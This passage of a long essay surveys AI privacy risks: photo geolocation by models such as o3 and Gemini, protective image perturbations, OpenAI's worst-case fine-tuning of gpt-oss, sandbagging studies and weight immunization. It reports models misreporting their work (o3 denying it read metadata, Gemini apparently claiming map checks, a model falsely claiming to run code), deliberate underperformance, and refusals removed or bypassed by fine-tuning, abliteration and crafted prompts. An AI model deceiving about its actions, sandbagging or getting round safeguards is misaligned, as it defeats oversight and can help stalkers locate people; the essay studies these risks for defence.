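People who publish interviews can edit them more thoroughly than by automatically masking the names of people, places and organisations. After such masking in Wen and Li's test, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of the 143 interviews. Replacing revealing details with false ones reduced average accuracy from 75% to 34%, though some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. It also makes the interviews less useful for research.

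A more promising method used records of the models' searches to train a small model to find revealing passages. Deleting those passages removed 2.6% of the text and reduced accuracy to 35%, compared with 62% after ordinary masking. The method may work less well against models that search differently.

People can share fewer specific details, since each detail narrows down who they could be. Deleting old posts may come too late because public archives of Reddit comments already exist. Lermen and colleagues took some of their test data from one of these archives.

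## Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph posted under a pseudonym can reveal the account holder's town, or even their street, without any text. General-purpose models probably learn to recognise places much as CLIP learned to recognise celebrities, because many photographs in their training data have captions that mention the location.

### From CLIP to GPT-4V

While developing CLIP, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it recognised many places. They measured this on Im2GPS, a set of 237 Flickr photographs with known coordinates. CLIP doesn't produce coordinates, so the researchers compared each photograph's embedding with those of a million other photographs with known locations, and used the closest match's location as the estimate. The estimate was within 1 km of the right place for 13.9% of the photographs. Several systems built to find locations did about as well, though the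 best did better.

In 2023 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V, which it had trained to refuse to name people, could identify where a photograph was taken. OpenAI judged that in most cases the model could identify the city but nothing more precise, which made it harder to find someone's exact location "via the model alone". It saw the ability as a privacy risk, but also thought it showed the model's knowledge of the world and could help people search for an item or a place.

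GPT-4 Turbo, a later model in the same family, did not have that limit. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested it on photographs that resemble social media posts. The model gave coordinates within 1 km of the right place for 60% of them.

### The o3 episode

The ability drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Users soon found that ChatGPT could now locate ordinary photographs, including one of a library in Australia. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) describes a test with eight photographs. The site counted five answers as correct, including one that placed a garden pavilion about a mile from its real location in Athens. ChatGPT identified an ice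 rink from the players' shirts and the signs behind the glass. It sounded just as sure about a photograph of a harbour in Maine, but its answer was a couple of dozen miles off.

OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 reports that the model refused all ordinary requests to identify people in photographs and 95% of those designed to get around its safeguards. The other image tests listed with these cover sexual content, self-harm and unfounded guesses about people. None of them covers finding where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4V for this two years earlier.

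OpenAI responded in a statement to the news site TechCrunch, quoted by PetaPixel, that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more useful for accessibility, research and finding locations in an emergency. It also said that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and acted against abuse. These measures don't cover a stalker who already knows who is in a photograph and needs the model only to work out the person's location.

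A month after OpenAI released the new models, a company representative said at a demonstration of their geospatial uses that OpenAI was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do", according to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025).

### Clues, knowledge and tools

*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes o3's attempt to locate a picture of a road, a house and some hills in El Granada, a small Californian town. The model picked out the poppies, the beach cottages and the shape of the hills. It then wrote short programs to crop and enlarge a car's number plate, which looked Californian. After nearly seven minutes and about 25 crops, it guessed Cambria, some 200 miles away, and gave "Half Moon Bay–El Granada" as its next choice.

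The second guess is weaker evidence than it seems, because Willison later learned that ChatGPT had given the model his location as Half Moon Bay, the neighbouring town. But o3 also gave convincing answers for photographs taken thousands of miles from him, in Madagascar and Buenos Aires. He had removed their metadata, which the camera stores in the file and which can include coordinates. Another user reported that o3 had read a photograph's metadata and then denied doing so. A fair test of what a model can work out from an image therefore has to remove metadata, the user's location and any memory of earlier conversations.

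A model depends on its weights to recognise a plant or a style of building and link it to the places where it is common. Cropping may let the model read details that are too small in the full picture, but it adds no knowledge. Willison was also impressed by Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't zoom in, so much of the ability must come from the weights.

Some clues are much more revealing than others. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, analysed the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while locating street panoramas. The model mentioned building style for 97% of them, but its answers were most accurate when it mentioned a station, bus stop or airport, followed by text or the local language. About half the answers were within 1.1 km, but the average error was 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suggest that the model looks for one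 decisive clue and can be far off without it. For instance, Spanish colonial buildings might suggest Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, so the model could choose a city in the wrong country.

Zhang and Cheng also describe Gemini checking its guesses against Google Maps and Street View, but they mention no such tools in their account of the experiment. Gemini may have written that it made these checks without making them.

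Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the contribution of tools more directly in *GEO-Detective*. Their system lets o3 crop revealing parts of a photograph, search the web for similar pictures and read the pages where they appear. The system uses more of these tools when a photograph seems difficult. The table compares the system with o3 answering a plain question, using 1,000 Flickr photographs but leaving out four that the researchers rated extremely difficult.

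| Difficulty | Right country, o3 | Right country, with tools | "Unknown", o3 | "Unknown", with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 74.0% | 77.3% | 21.9% | 18.6% |
| Moderate | 60.1% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Difficult | 35.5% | 40.1% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Very difficult | 25.8% | 28.9% | 55.7% | 28.9% |

On difficult photographs, the tools mainly made the model answer more often. Its response rate rose from 54% to 77%, but the share of answers that named the right country fell from about 65% to 52%. Web search alone lowered country accuracy on moderately difficult photographs from 60.1% to 50.9%, because similar pictures from elsewhere misled the model.

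Searching may also help less with a photograph that has never been online. A search for a Flickr picture can find the original page, with a caption that names the place. When the researchers also tried 500 newer photographs from six Californian cities, the tools helped with difficult pictures but slightly reduced accuracy on some easier ones.

### How accuracy depends on the photograph

Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of photographs with the metadata removed. Zhang and Cheng used 300 panoramas from the world's most populous cities. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) introduced KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 street view images from across South Korea. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on street views from many countries and on DoxBench, a set of everyday photographs from California. The table shows the best score on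 each set by a model given only the photograph.

| Photographs | Study | Best model | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like social media posts | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 61.0% |
| Panoramas of large cities | Zhang and Cheng | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% |
| Flickr (Im2GPS) | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 23.2% |
| People in private spaces (DoxBench) | Wang, Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% |
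| Flickr (Im2GPS3k) | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 19.1% |
| South Korea (KoreaGEO) | Wang, Shao and Kim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% |
| Street views from many countries | Wang, Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% |

The 61% figure comes from GPTGeoChat, a collection of 1,000 pictures, about 85% of which contain text such as shop signs. All 25 models' scores on this set are whole-number percentages, which suggests that Grainge and colleagues used only about 100 of the pictures. If so, GPT-4.1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60%, by a single photograph.

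On the fourth set, 500 street scenes from around the world, GPT-4.1 was again the best model but placed only 11.6% of them within 100 km of the true location. Many of these scenes show rural roads with few distinctive features. Zhang and Cheng's panoramas were much easier because each shows a large city in all four directions. A model that recognised the city could also meet their 25 km threshold without knowing the street, because every panorama came from within 10 km of the city's listed coordinates.

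Some models scored badly because they didn't always answer. o3 placed only 37% of the GPTGeoChat pictures within 1 km, but across the four sets it gave no usable coordinates for a third of the photographs, because it refused or left the coordinates out. It still had the highest average accuracy at naming the city, 41.3%.

The caption posted with a photograph can affect location accuracy more than the choice of model. Wang, Shao and Kim paired each Korean image with two AI-written captions. An ordinary caption about daily life made little difference, raising o3's accuracy within 1 km from 9.9% to 13.9% and lowering GPT-4o's from 7.6% to 5.8%. A check-in-style caption that revealed the place or its surroundings raised o3's accuracy to 46.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 15.9% to 56.5%. Much of that gain comes from reading the caption, so it is weak evidence of visual ability, but people do post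 such captions.

Models also located images from Seoul most accurately and often mistook other Korean cities for it. This makes Seoul residents easier to locate from a photo, while someone searching for a person elsewhere in the country may get a confident but wrong answer.

The newest models in these tests were not clearly better than older ones. On DoxBench, GPT-5 placed 19.1% of the photographs within 1 km and GPT-4.1 placed 16.8%. On the street views, both scored 5.1%, which appears to be five pictures out of 99. OpenAI has since retired o3, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than any of those tested.

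### People and purpose-built locators

Wang, Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people without special training had an average error 21 times as large as the models'. A few guesses on the wrong continent can greatly raise an average like this, so the typical gap may be smaller. Skilled players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street views come from, would be much harder to beat.

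PIGEON, a 2024 model built to locate photographs, divides the Earth's surface into cells and predicts which one a photograph comes from. A version for ordinary photographs placed 14.8% of the Im2GPS set within 1 km of the true location, compared with 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The comparison may overstate GPT-4.1's advantage, because the pictures have been online since at least 2008 and some may have been in its training data. Still, the result fits Grainge and colleagues' statement that general models often match or beat specialised ones.

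The two kinds of system also overlap, since developers made the locators StreetCLIP and GeoCLIP by adapting CLIP. They trained StreetCLIP to match street views with text about cities, and GeoCLIP to match photographs with coordinates. Open-weight models did worse than hosted ones in Grainge and colleagues' test, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, scored 36% on GPTGeoChat. Fine-tuning may close much of that gap. Zhang and Cheng describe a project in which fine-tuning on a few thousand detailed location captions made smaller models highly competitive with larger proprietary ones.

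### Helpful and harmful uses

Working out where a photograph was taken can help rescuers reach people after a disaster, and it is useful for navigation and geography lessons. Grainge and colleagues doubt that current models suit disaster response or environmental monitoring, because these require accurate answers for scenes without distinctive clues. The models do best on the kind of pictures people post of their own lives. The objection is therefore weaker when rescuers work from residents' own photographs, which may well contain a street sign or a shop front.

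The harms include stalking, surveillance and the tracking of protesters. Wang, Li and colleagues mention a man who worked out a Japanese singer's address from her selfies and assaulted her. The case was reported in 2019, before any of these models existed. The models make such searches easier for people with less patience or skill. Grainge and colleagues also expect companies to use the models commercially, for example to extract location data from customers' pictures for advertising.

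### Limiting the level of detail

Providers can train models to refuse questions about where a photograph was taken, but a refusal may still reveal a lot. Wang, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused many of these questions, but in more than 94% of the refusals they described the clues to the location in detail and withheld only the final answer. With carefully written prompts, both models answered every time.

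A provider could instead let the model give locations only down to a chosen level of detail, such as the country or city. Mendes, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024). They created GPTGeoChat, a set of conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where a photograph was taken, and labelled how much each reply revealed. They tested whether other models could detect replies that went beyond a set limit. General models did this about as well as specially trained ones when the limit was the country or city. The moderating model seemed to need training on labelled examples to detect finer details, such as the name of a restaurant or building, which matter most to someone hiding from a stalker.

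A limit of this kind would keep many harmless uses, such as learning which country a holiday picture shows, but would block an emergency service that needs the exact spot. It would also protect people unequally, because naming the city reveals far more about someone in El Granada than about someone in Tokyo. A limit based on how many people live in the area might work better. The moderator would also have to follow the whole conversation, because a series of questions often draws out more than a single question. These measures would not restrain people who run an open-weight model themselves.

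People can also limit what a photograph reveals by editing it before they post it. Wang, Li and colleagues tested software that redraws houses, trees and plants to suggest another country. On the edited photographs, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right country in 50% of its answers, down from 100% on the originals. The other four models were still right in 70% to 85% of their answers. The edits also change what the picture shows, which many people would not want in a record of their own lives.

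### Misleading the model with small changes

*Protective perturbations* are changes to a photograph that people should barely notice but that mislead a model. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, designed one for locations. Their method first estimates which part of a photograph's embedding represents the place:

$$z_{\text{geo}} \approx f(x) - g(t)$$

Here $f(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the photograph $x$. GPT-4o writes a description $t$ of the scene that leaves out every clue to its location, and $g(t)$ is CLIP's embedding of that description. Subtracting it should leave mostly information about the place. The method then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that hides this information and keeps the rest:

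$$\min_{\delta}\ S\big(f(x+\delta),\, z_{\text{geo}}\big) - \beta\, S\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big)$$

$S$ measures the similarity of two embeddings, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method preserves the rest of the scene. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The full method adds similar terms for objects that reveal the location, such as landmarks, and for small patches of the picture. Because the weights of commercial models are secret, Liu and colleagues calculate the change using three public versions of CLIP and rely on it to mislead other models too.

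In tests by its developers on street views, GeoShield cut GPT-4o's accuracy within 1 km from 7.3% to 1.1% and Claude 3.5's from 4.9% to 0.1%. It worked less well on Gemini 2.5, whose accuracy fell from 8.7% to 4.7%. Wang, Li and colleagues later tested GeoShield on some of the same street views and found much weaker protection. The table compares the two teams' results for GPT-4.1.

| Distance | Liu: original | Liu: protected | Wang: original | Wang: protected |
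|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 9.1% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 25 km | 23.2% | 3.6% | 24.2% | 16.2% |
| 750 km | 78.0% | 20.9% | 77.8% | 59.6% |

Wang's team was promoting a rival method and apparently used only 99 of the roughly 1,600 pictures. But the two teams reported similar figures for the original photographs at the 25 km and 750 km thresholds, and the gap between their figures for the protected ones is too large to be due to chance. The teams may have used different image sizes, prompts or reasoning settings. If such details can remove most of the protection, users can't rely on it, because they don't know how someone will process their pictures.

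On the everyday photographs in DoxBench, GeoShield lowered the share that GPT-5 placed within 1 km of the true location from 19.1% to 10.0%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's share only from 19.4% to 17.1%. Wang's own method reduced both to 2.3%. It partly regenerates the picture with an image generator, adjusting each step so that GeoCLIP matches the result to a false location. Both models still placed about a third of the protected photographs within 25 km. The method takes about two minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card, three times as long as GeoShield.

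An attacker can also try to remove the protective changes from a photograph with software. When Wang and colleagues did this in a small test, the share of protected photographs that Claude Opus 4.5 located to within 1 km rose from zero to 13.3%. The share was 20.0% for unprotected photographs run through the same software.

A much simpler measure, tested in GEO-Detective, is to write on the picture that geolocation is prohibited. This raised o3's rate of "unknown" answers from 33% to 94%, and from 21% to 84% when o3 had the search and cropping tools. However, the notice spoils the picture, and it works only if the model follows it and nobody crops it out or paints over it.

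These measures only help if the owner applies them before posting the photograph. Anyone can save a copy and try to locate it with a newer model, so a perturbation that misleads every current model may fail later.

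## Testing a model's worst case before release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies or take them back. To find out before release what others could turn the model into, the developer has to alter it as they might. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of text-only language models that anyone can now download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The test covered biology and cybersecurity, but a developer could use the same method to measure how well a model identifies people.

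### How OpenAI altered its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

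The team trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The team then trained it in biology, using expert material and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

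The model's biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. The released version's score alone would not have shown this ability. However, even the fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

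Fine-tuning barely improved the cybersecurity scores. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. The browser rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon. No model in the comparison could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

### Danger thresholds and marginal risk

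OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test. One was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, a danger threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI had already judged its hosted model o3 to be below High, so it used o3 as the baseline. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did not beat it on any cybersecurity test. On outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. An internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High. This conclusion relies heavily on the earlier judgment about o3, so any mistake in that judgment would carry over.

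The other question concerned *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

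OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. The other models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison may exaggerate what gpt-oss added. It is sensible to err towards overestimating the difference before a release, but the true difference remains unknown.

The answer also depended on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with an older open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. If the two newer models had come out a few months later, the same test would have made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over existing open-weight models.

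Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a steady rise in danger. If ten releases each add two points to the best open model's score, each increase looks small, but together they add twenty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk. A developer could also compare every new model with the same older model to reveal the total increase.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its worst-case testing method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data and tested a stronger way of running the model as an agent, but declined to use that setup for every test because it expected little benefit. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that better methods could raise the scores substantially.

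### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability being tested, or because it refused, misunderstood the prompt or needed a tool. Fine-tuning narrows down the explanations, but it can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. Researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know to measure how often this happens.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they could use the password to see the model's full ability, they knew how much each attempt had missed.

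| What the testers had | How much ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| A few good answers to coding or maths problems | Nearly all of it, and one answer was often enough to recover most |
| Good answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, but only with a few hundred answers |
| Answers from a mediocre model | Part of it, however many answers they used |
| Good answers from a subject that was never locked | Little |
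| Only a way to mark answers right or wrong | Most of it in coding, much less in maths |

Reinforcement learning needs only the marking in the last row, but it can strengthen only answers that the model already gives sometimes. The locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the maths problems, so it almost never gave a right answer for the training to reward. It did better at coding from the start.

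OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning for its gpt-oss result. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models deliberately trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning in a test modelled on OpenAI's biology work, but that training on example answers quickly restored the ability. These findings give no sign that gpt-oss was underperforming, but they are a reason to try both kinds of training.

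Good examples of a task are hard to find when a model may already be better at it than the people testing it. This is less of a problem for identification, because the right answer is the name of the person who appears in the photograph or wrote the text. A tester with labelled samples therefore has perfect examples, even if no human could do the task.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities, because their developers had recently trained them to do the task well. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after their initial training. The method also tests only for abilities that some prompt could bring out, and doesn't cover what a model could do with tools or learn from a long training run.

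An improvement after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models, some of which had learned to hide abilities. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that was hiding something, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Even with this method, the testers classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can be made to do than for detecting whether it was hiding anything. Training the models to stop refusing did not recover the hidden abilities, which suggests that removing refusals is not enough to measure a worst case.

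Developers can also recover a hidden ability without fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents a method that worked about as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models.

### Limiting how much the model can learn

Full fine-tuning can teach a model almost anything, so success says little about what was there before. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by training only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable weights. They expected a model to need fewer weights to learn a behaviour that it already tends towards. Their measure is a ratio:

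$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

Here $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after a share $p$ of its weights is trained, and $e(1)$ is the same measure after all of them are trained. A value near 1 at a small $p$ suggests that the behaviour was already easy to elicit.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The model learned all three behaviours when all the weights of a LoRA adapter were trained, and none when too few were. When 5% were trained, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

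In another experiment, the team built five models with a hidden flaw and five similar models without it. Training 5% of the weights distinguished the two groups, but ten kinds of prompt attack did not. The training method needs examples of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses the behaviour. It also measures what a model tends to do, so it may not work as well for abilities such as recognising a face.

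### Which versions the Apertus developers tested

Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre developed Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that before the public release they tested each release candidate alongside an "abliterated" version, from which they had removed the internal signal that leads to refusals. They also gave outside evaluators access to these versions, and tested in five languages because safeguards can be weaker in less common ones.

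Removing refusals through abliteration let the tests show more of what the models could do. In one test of borderline requests, many of them harmless, the share that the smaller model refused rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of its training. Testing only the released version would therefore have revealed little about the model's abilities. The team found no danger in the abliterated versions that it considered serious enough to block the release.

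The tests left out the other half of OpenAI's method, training the model to get better at harmful tasks. Xu and colleagues write that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability, but an attacker could weaken that protection with further training. Such training can be expensive, and a public research project may not be able to match OpenAI's effort. But a few small LoRA runs would cost far less and give a better idea of how easily training could make the model more capable of harmful tasks.

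### Whether safety tests cover identification

In August 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but not the ability to identify people. The gpt-oss models can't process photographs or recordings, but they could still help identify authors or link pseudonymous accounts. The biology test also improved the model's web browsing, a central skill for an agent that links accounts to people.

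The gpt-oss card reports tests on personal data, but these check whether the model's answers comply with OpenAI's policies. On the harder set, 88.8% of the larger model's answers complied. In another test, the model answered factual questions about people correctly 29.8% of the time. That test supplies the name, which a model identifying someone would have to work out. It might still serve as an easy-to-run warning test, since in the study by Desai and colleagues, a model's familiarity with a name predicted whether it could recognise that person's writing.

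OpenAI's system cards for models that accept images or sound also emphasize refusals. They report how often GPT-4V and o3 refused to name people in photographs and how often GPT-4o refused to identify voices. The GPT-4V card also considers how precisely the model could identify where a photograph was taken, which is closer to a test of ability, but it doesn't include fine-tuning the model to see how much it could improve.

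Apertus 1.5 accepts images and audio, so it could in principle have any of these abilities. Xu and colleagues compare their tests with two standard lists of AI risks, and the comparison includes no test of identifying faces, voices, authors or locations. They mark privacy as "Mitigated by Design" because the developers filtered personal information out of the training data and used a training method that reduces word-for-word memorisation. These steps probably make it harder for the model to name people from memory, but they offer much less protection against matching two photographs or recordings, which doesn't require names.

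The gap may exist because safety frameworks like OpenAI's focus on severe harm, and identification usually harms one person at a time. But a cheap tool can do this to many people. There is also no widely accepted threshold for how well a model may identify people before its developer should hold it back. A developer would have to choose one before testing, because afterward it might be tempted to choose one the model passes.

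### An illustrative test for face identification

This example applies OpenAI's method to faces. *All the numbers are invented.* A developer plans to publish the weights of a new model that accepts images and text, and wants to know how easily someone could turn it into a face identifier.

The developer recruits 2,500 volunteers whose photographs have never been online, so the model can't have seen them in training. It photographs each volunteer on two days and crops the pictures tightly to reduce clues from clothes and backgrounds. The developer puts one photograph of each of 500 volunteers into a gallery, then searches it with the second photographs of those 500 and with photographs of the other 2,000. It sets each system's threshold so that 1% of the searches for people not in the gallery return a name, and measures recall, the share of people in the gallery that the system names correctly.

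The developer trains only on labelled photographs of people who are not among the volunteers. It first uses photographs of 100 people to train a probe on the model's frozen features. The probe learns which features differ between people, and the developer then uses it to compare photographs of the volunteers. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model with LoRA at three budgets, using photographs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people.

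An older open-weight model goes through the same procedure. A third network starts with random weights and is trained on the same photographs. A dedicated face recogniser, which anyone can download and use without further training, scores 95%.

| Method (invented results) | New model | Older open model | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0% | 6% | – |
| Probe on frozen features | 34% | 22% | – |
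| Fine-tuning, 100 people | 52% | 31% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 people | 66% | 53% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 people | 74% | 72% | 48% |

The new model looks safer than the older one when asked a plain question, because it refuses, but it looks less safe when tested with the probe. The probe's 34% is good evidence that the new model's features already separated faces, because a single layer trained on 100 other people can't have learned what the volunteers look like. Users of a hosted version might not be able to get the same result, since they might not have access to the features.

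The network trained from scratch shows how much of each score comes from the training photographs. With 100 people, it learns almost nothing, so nearly all of the new model's 52% depends on what that model had learned before. With 10,000 people, the photographs alone are enough for 48%, so the developer would be wrong to describe all of the new model's 74% as a latent ability.

Testing three budgets shows how quickly the ability appears, which a single score can't. The new model makes most of its gains early, which suggests its existing features suit the task. But the gains might also slow because the small LoRA matrices can't store any more, which the developer could check by fine-tuning all the weights once. The score is still rising at the largest budget, so 74% is a lower limit on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

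The dedicated recogniser scored 95%, so the photographs are clear enough for the task and the new model's errors mostly reflect its own weakness. Another method or more data might do better, so 95% is a reference point rather than a ceiling. If every system had scored 95%, the test would have been too easy to reveal any differences between them.

Comparing the new model with the older one helps measure the marginal risk of release. With 500 searches, chance alone could move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, so 74% and 72% are effectively equal. The 21-point gap with photographs of only 100 people is far too large to be due to chance. The new model does about as well with 100 people as the older one does with 1,000. Its release would therefore help people with little data much more than people with a lot.

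Someone who only wants to match faces could download the dedicated recogniser instead of using either model, so the release adds very little for them, even if they have no data. The test does not measure other advantages of a general model, such as searching with a description or naming celebrities from memory, which would need their own tests.

The score also doesn't predict how reliable a real search would be, because that depends on how many of the people being looked up are in the gallery. If someone used the best version of the new model to look up 10,000 strangers, 100 of whom were in the gallery, it would correctly name about 74 people at the same threshold and give a false name to about 99 others.

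The same design could lead to a different decision for other kinds of identification. Good face recognisers are already free, but when Desai and colleagues tested models on naming authors, the open-weight model did far worse than the best hosted one. Publishing weights that could match the hosted model would give people an ability they may not be able to download elsewhere.

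## Training weights to resist a forbidden use

A developer that finds a worrying ability before release can keep the model on its own servers or accept the risk and publish the weights. Some researchers are working on another option, *immunization*, which alters the weights before release so that the model still does its intended job but is hard to retrain for a particular harmful one. Task blocking was an early form of immunization.

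### Task blocking

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson and colleagues set a demanding goal. Someone with a harmful purpose should gain nothing by starting from the published model instead of training a new one from scratch. They express the advantage of starting from the published model as

$$E_n = \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the published weights, $\theta_r$ is a set of random weights, and $D_n$ is a set of $n$ labelled examples of the harmful task. $F$ is a collection of training methods and settings, and $M$ measures how well the finished model does the harmful task. Perfect blocking would make $E_n$ zero or less for every $n$. The maximum represents an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best result. A second version compares the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, but the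 team did not test it.

Their algorithm plays both sides of the contest. To block a model from identifying gender while keeping its ability to classify professions, it repeats these steps:

1. It copies the current model and attaches a new head for identifying gender.
2. In an *inner loop*, it trains the copy on gender for a few steps, as an attacker would.
3. After each step, it measures the copy's error on fresh examples.
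4. In an *outer loop*, it changes the original model's weights so that the copy would have made larger errors, while keeping the original good at professions.
5. It improves the simulated attacker's head and learning rate (the size of each training step), so that the next round is harder to defend against.

The outer loop therefore minimises

$$\ell_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

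where $\theta_k$ is the copy's weights after $k$ steps of the inner loop, and each $\ell$ is an error. With only two answers to choose from, a model could satisfy this formula by always giving the wrong one, which would reveal gender just as clearly. The algorithm prevents this by letting the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the copy's answers before scoring them.

### The experiment on biographies

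Henderson and colleagues tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. In the original texts, even a model with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", so that pre-training would give an attacker an advantage that the method could try to remove.

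They ran the blocking algorithm for 50,000 rounds and then attacked the resulting model themselves. For each amount of training data, they tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the best, and repeated the whole search six times. With every amount of data, the blocked model was about as good at identifying gender as a model that started from random weights. An inner loop of only 16 steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older technique, which removes gender information from the features without simulating any later training, made no apparent difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. This is consistent with the difficulties Song and Shmatikov had with censoring.

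A protected model that performs only as well as one starting from random weights can still learn the task, because the model starting from random weights also learns from the attacker's examples. The protection is more useful for large models, which few attackers could train from scratch, but the experiment didn't include one.

The blocked model learned to identify professions from a few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny did. Henderson and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because the blocking procedure had already trained the model on that task. They did not test whether it could still learn other harmless tasks, and they left stronger attacks, such as adding small trainable parts to the model, for later work. The developer also has to choose the forbidden task in advance and collect examples of it.

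### Slowing a probe down

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, gave immunization a mathematical definition for a simpler attack, in which someone trains a probe on frozen features. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the probe's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. How quickly this succeeds depends on the *condition number*:

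$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}, \qquad H = \theta^{\top} K \theta$$

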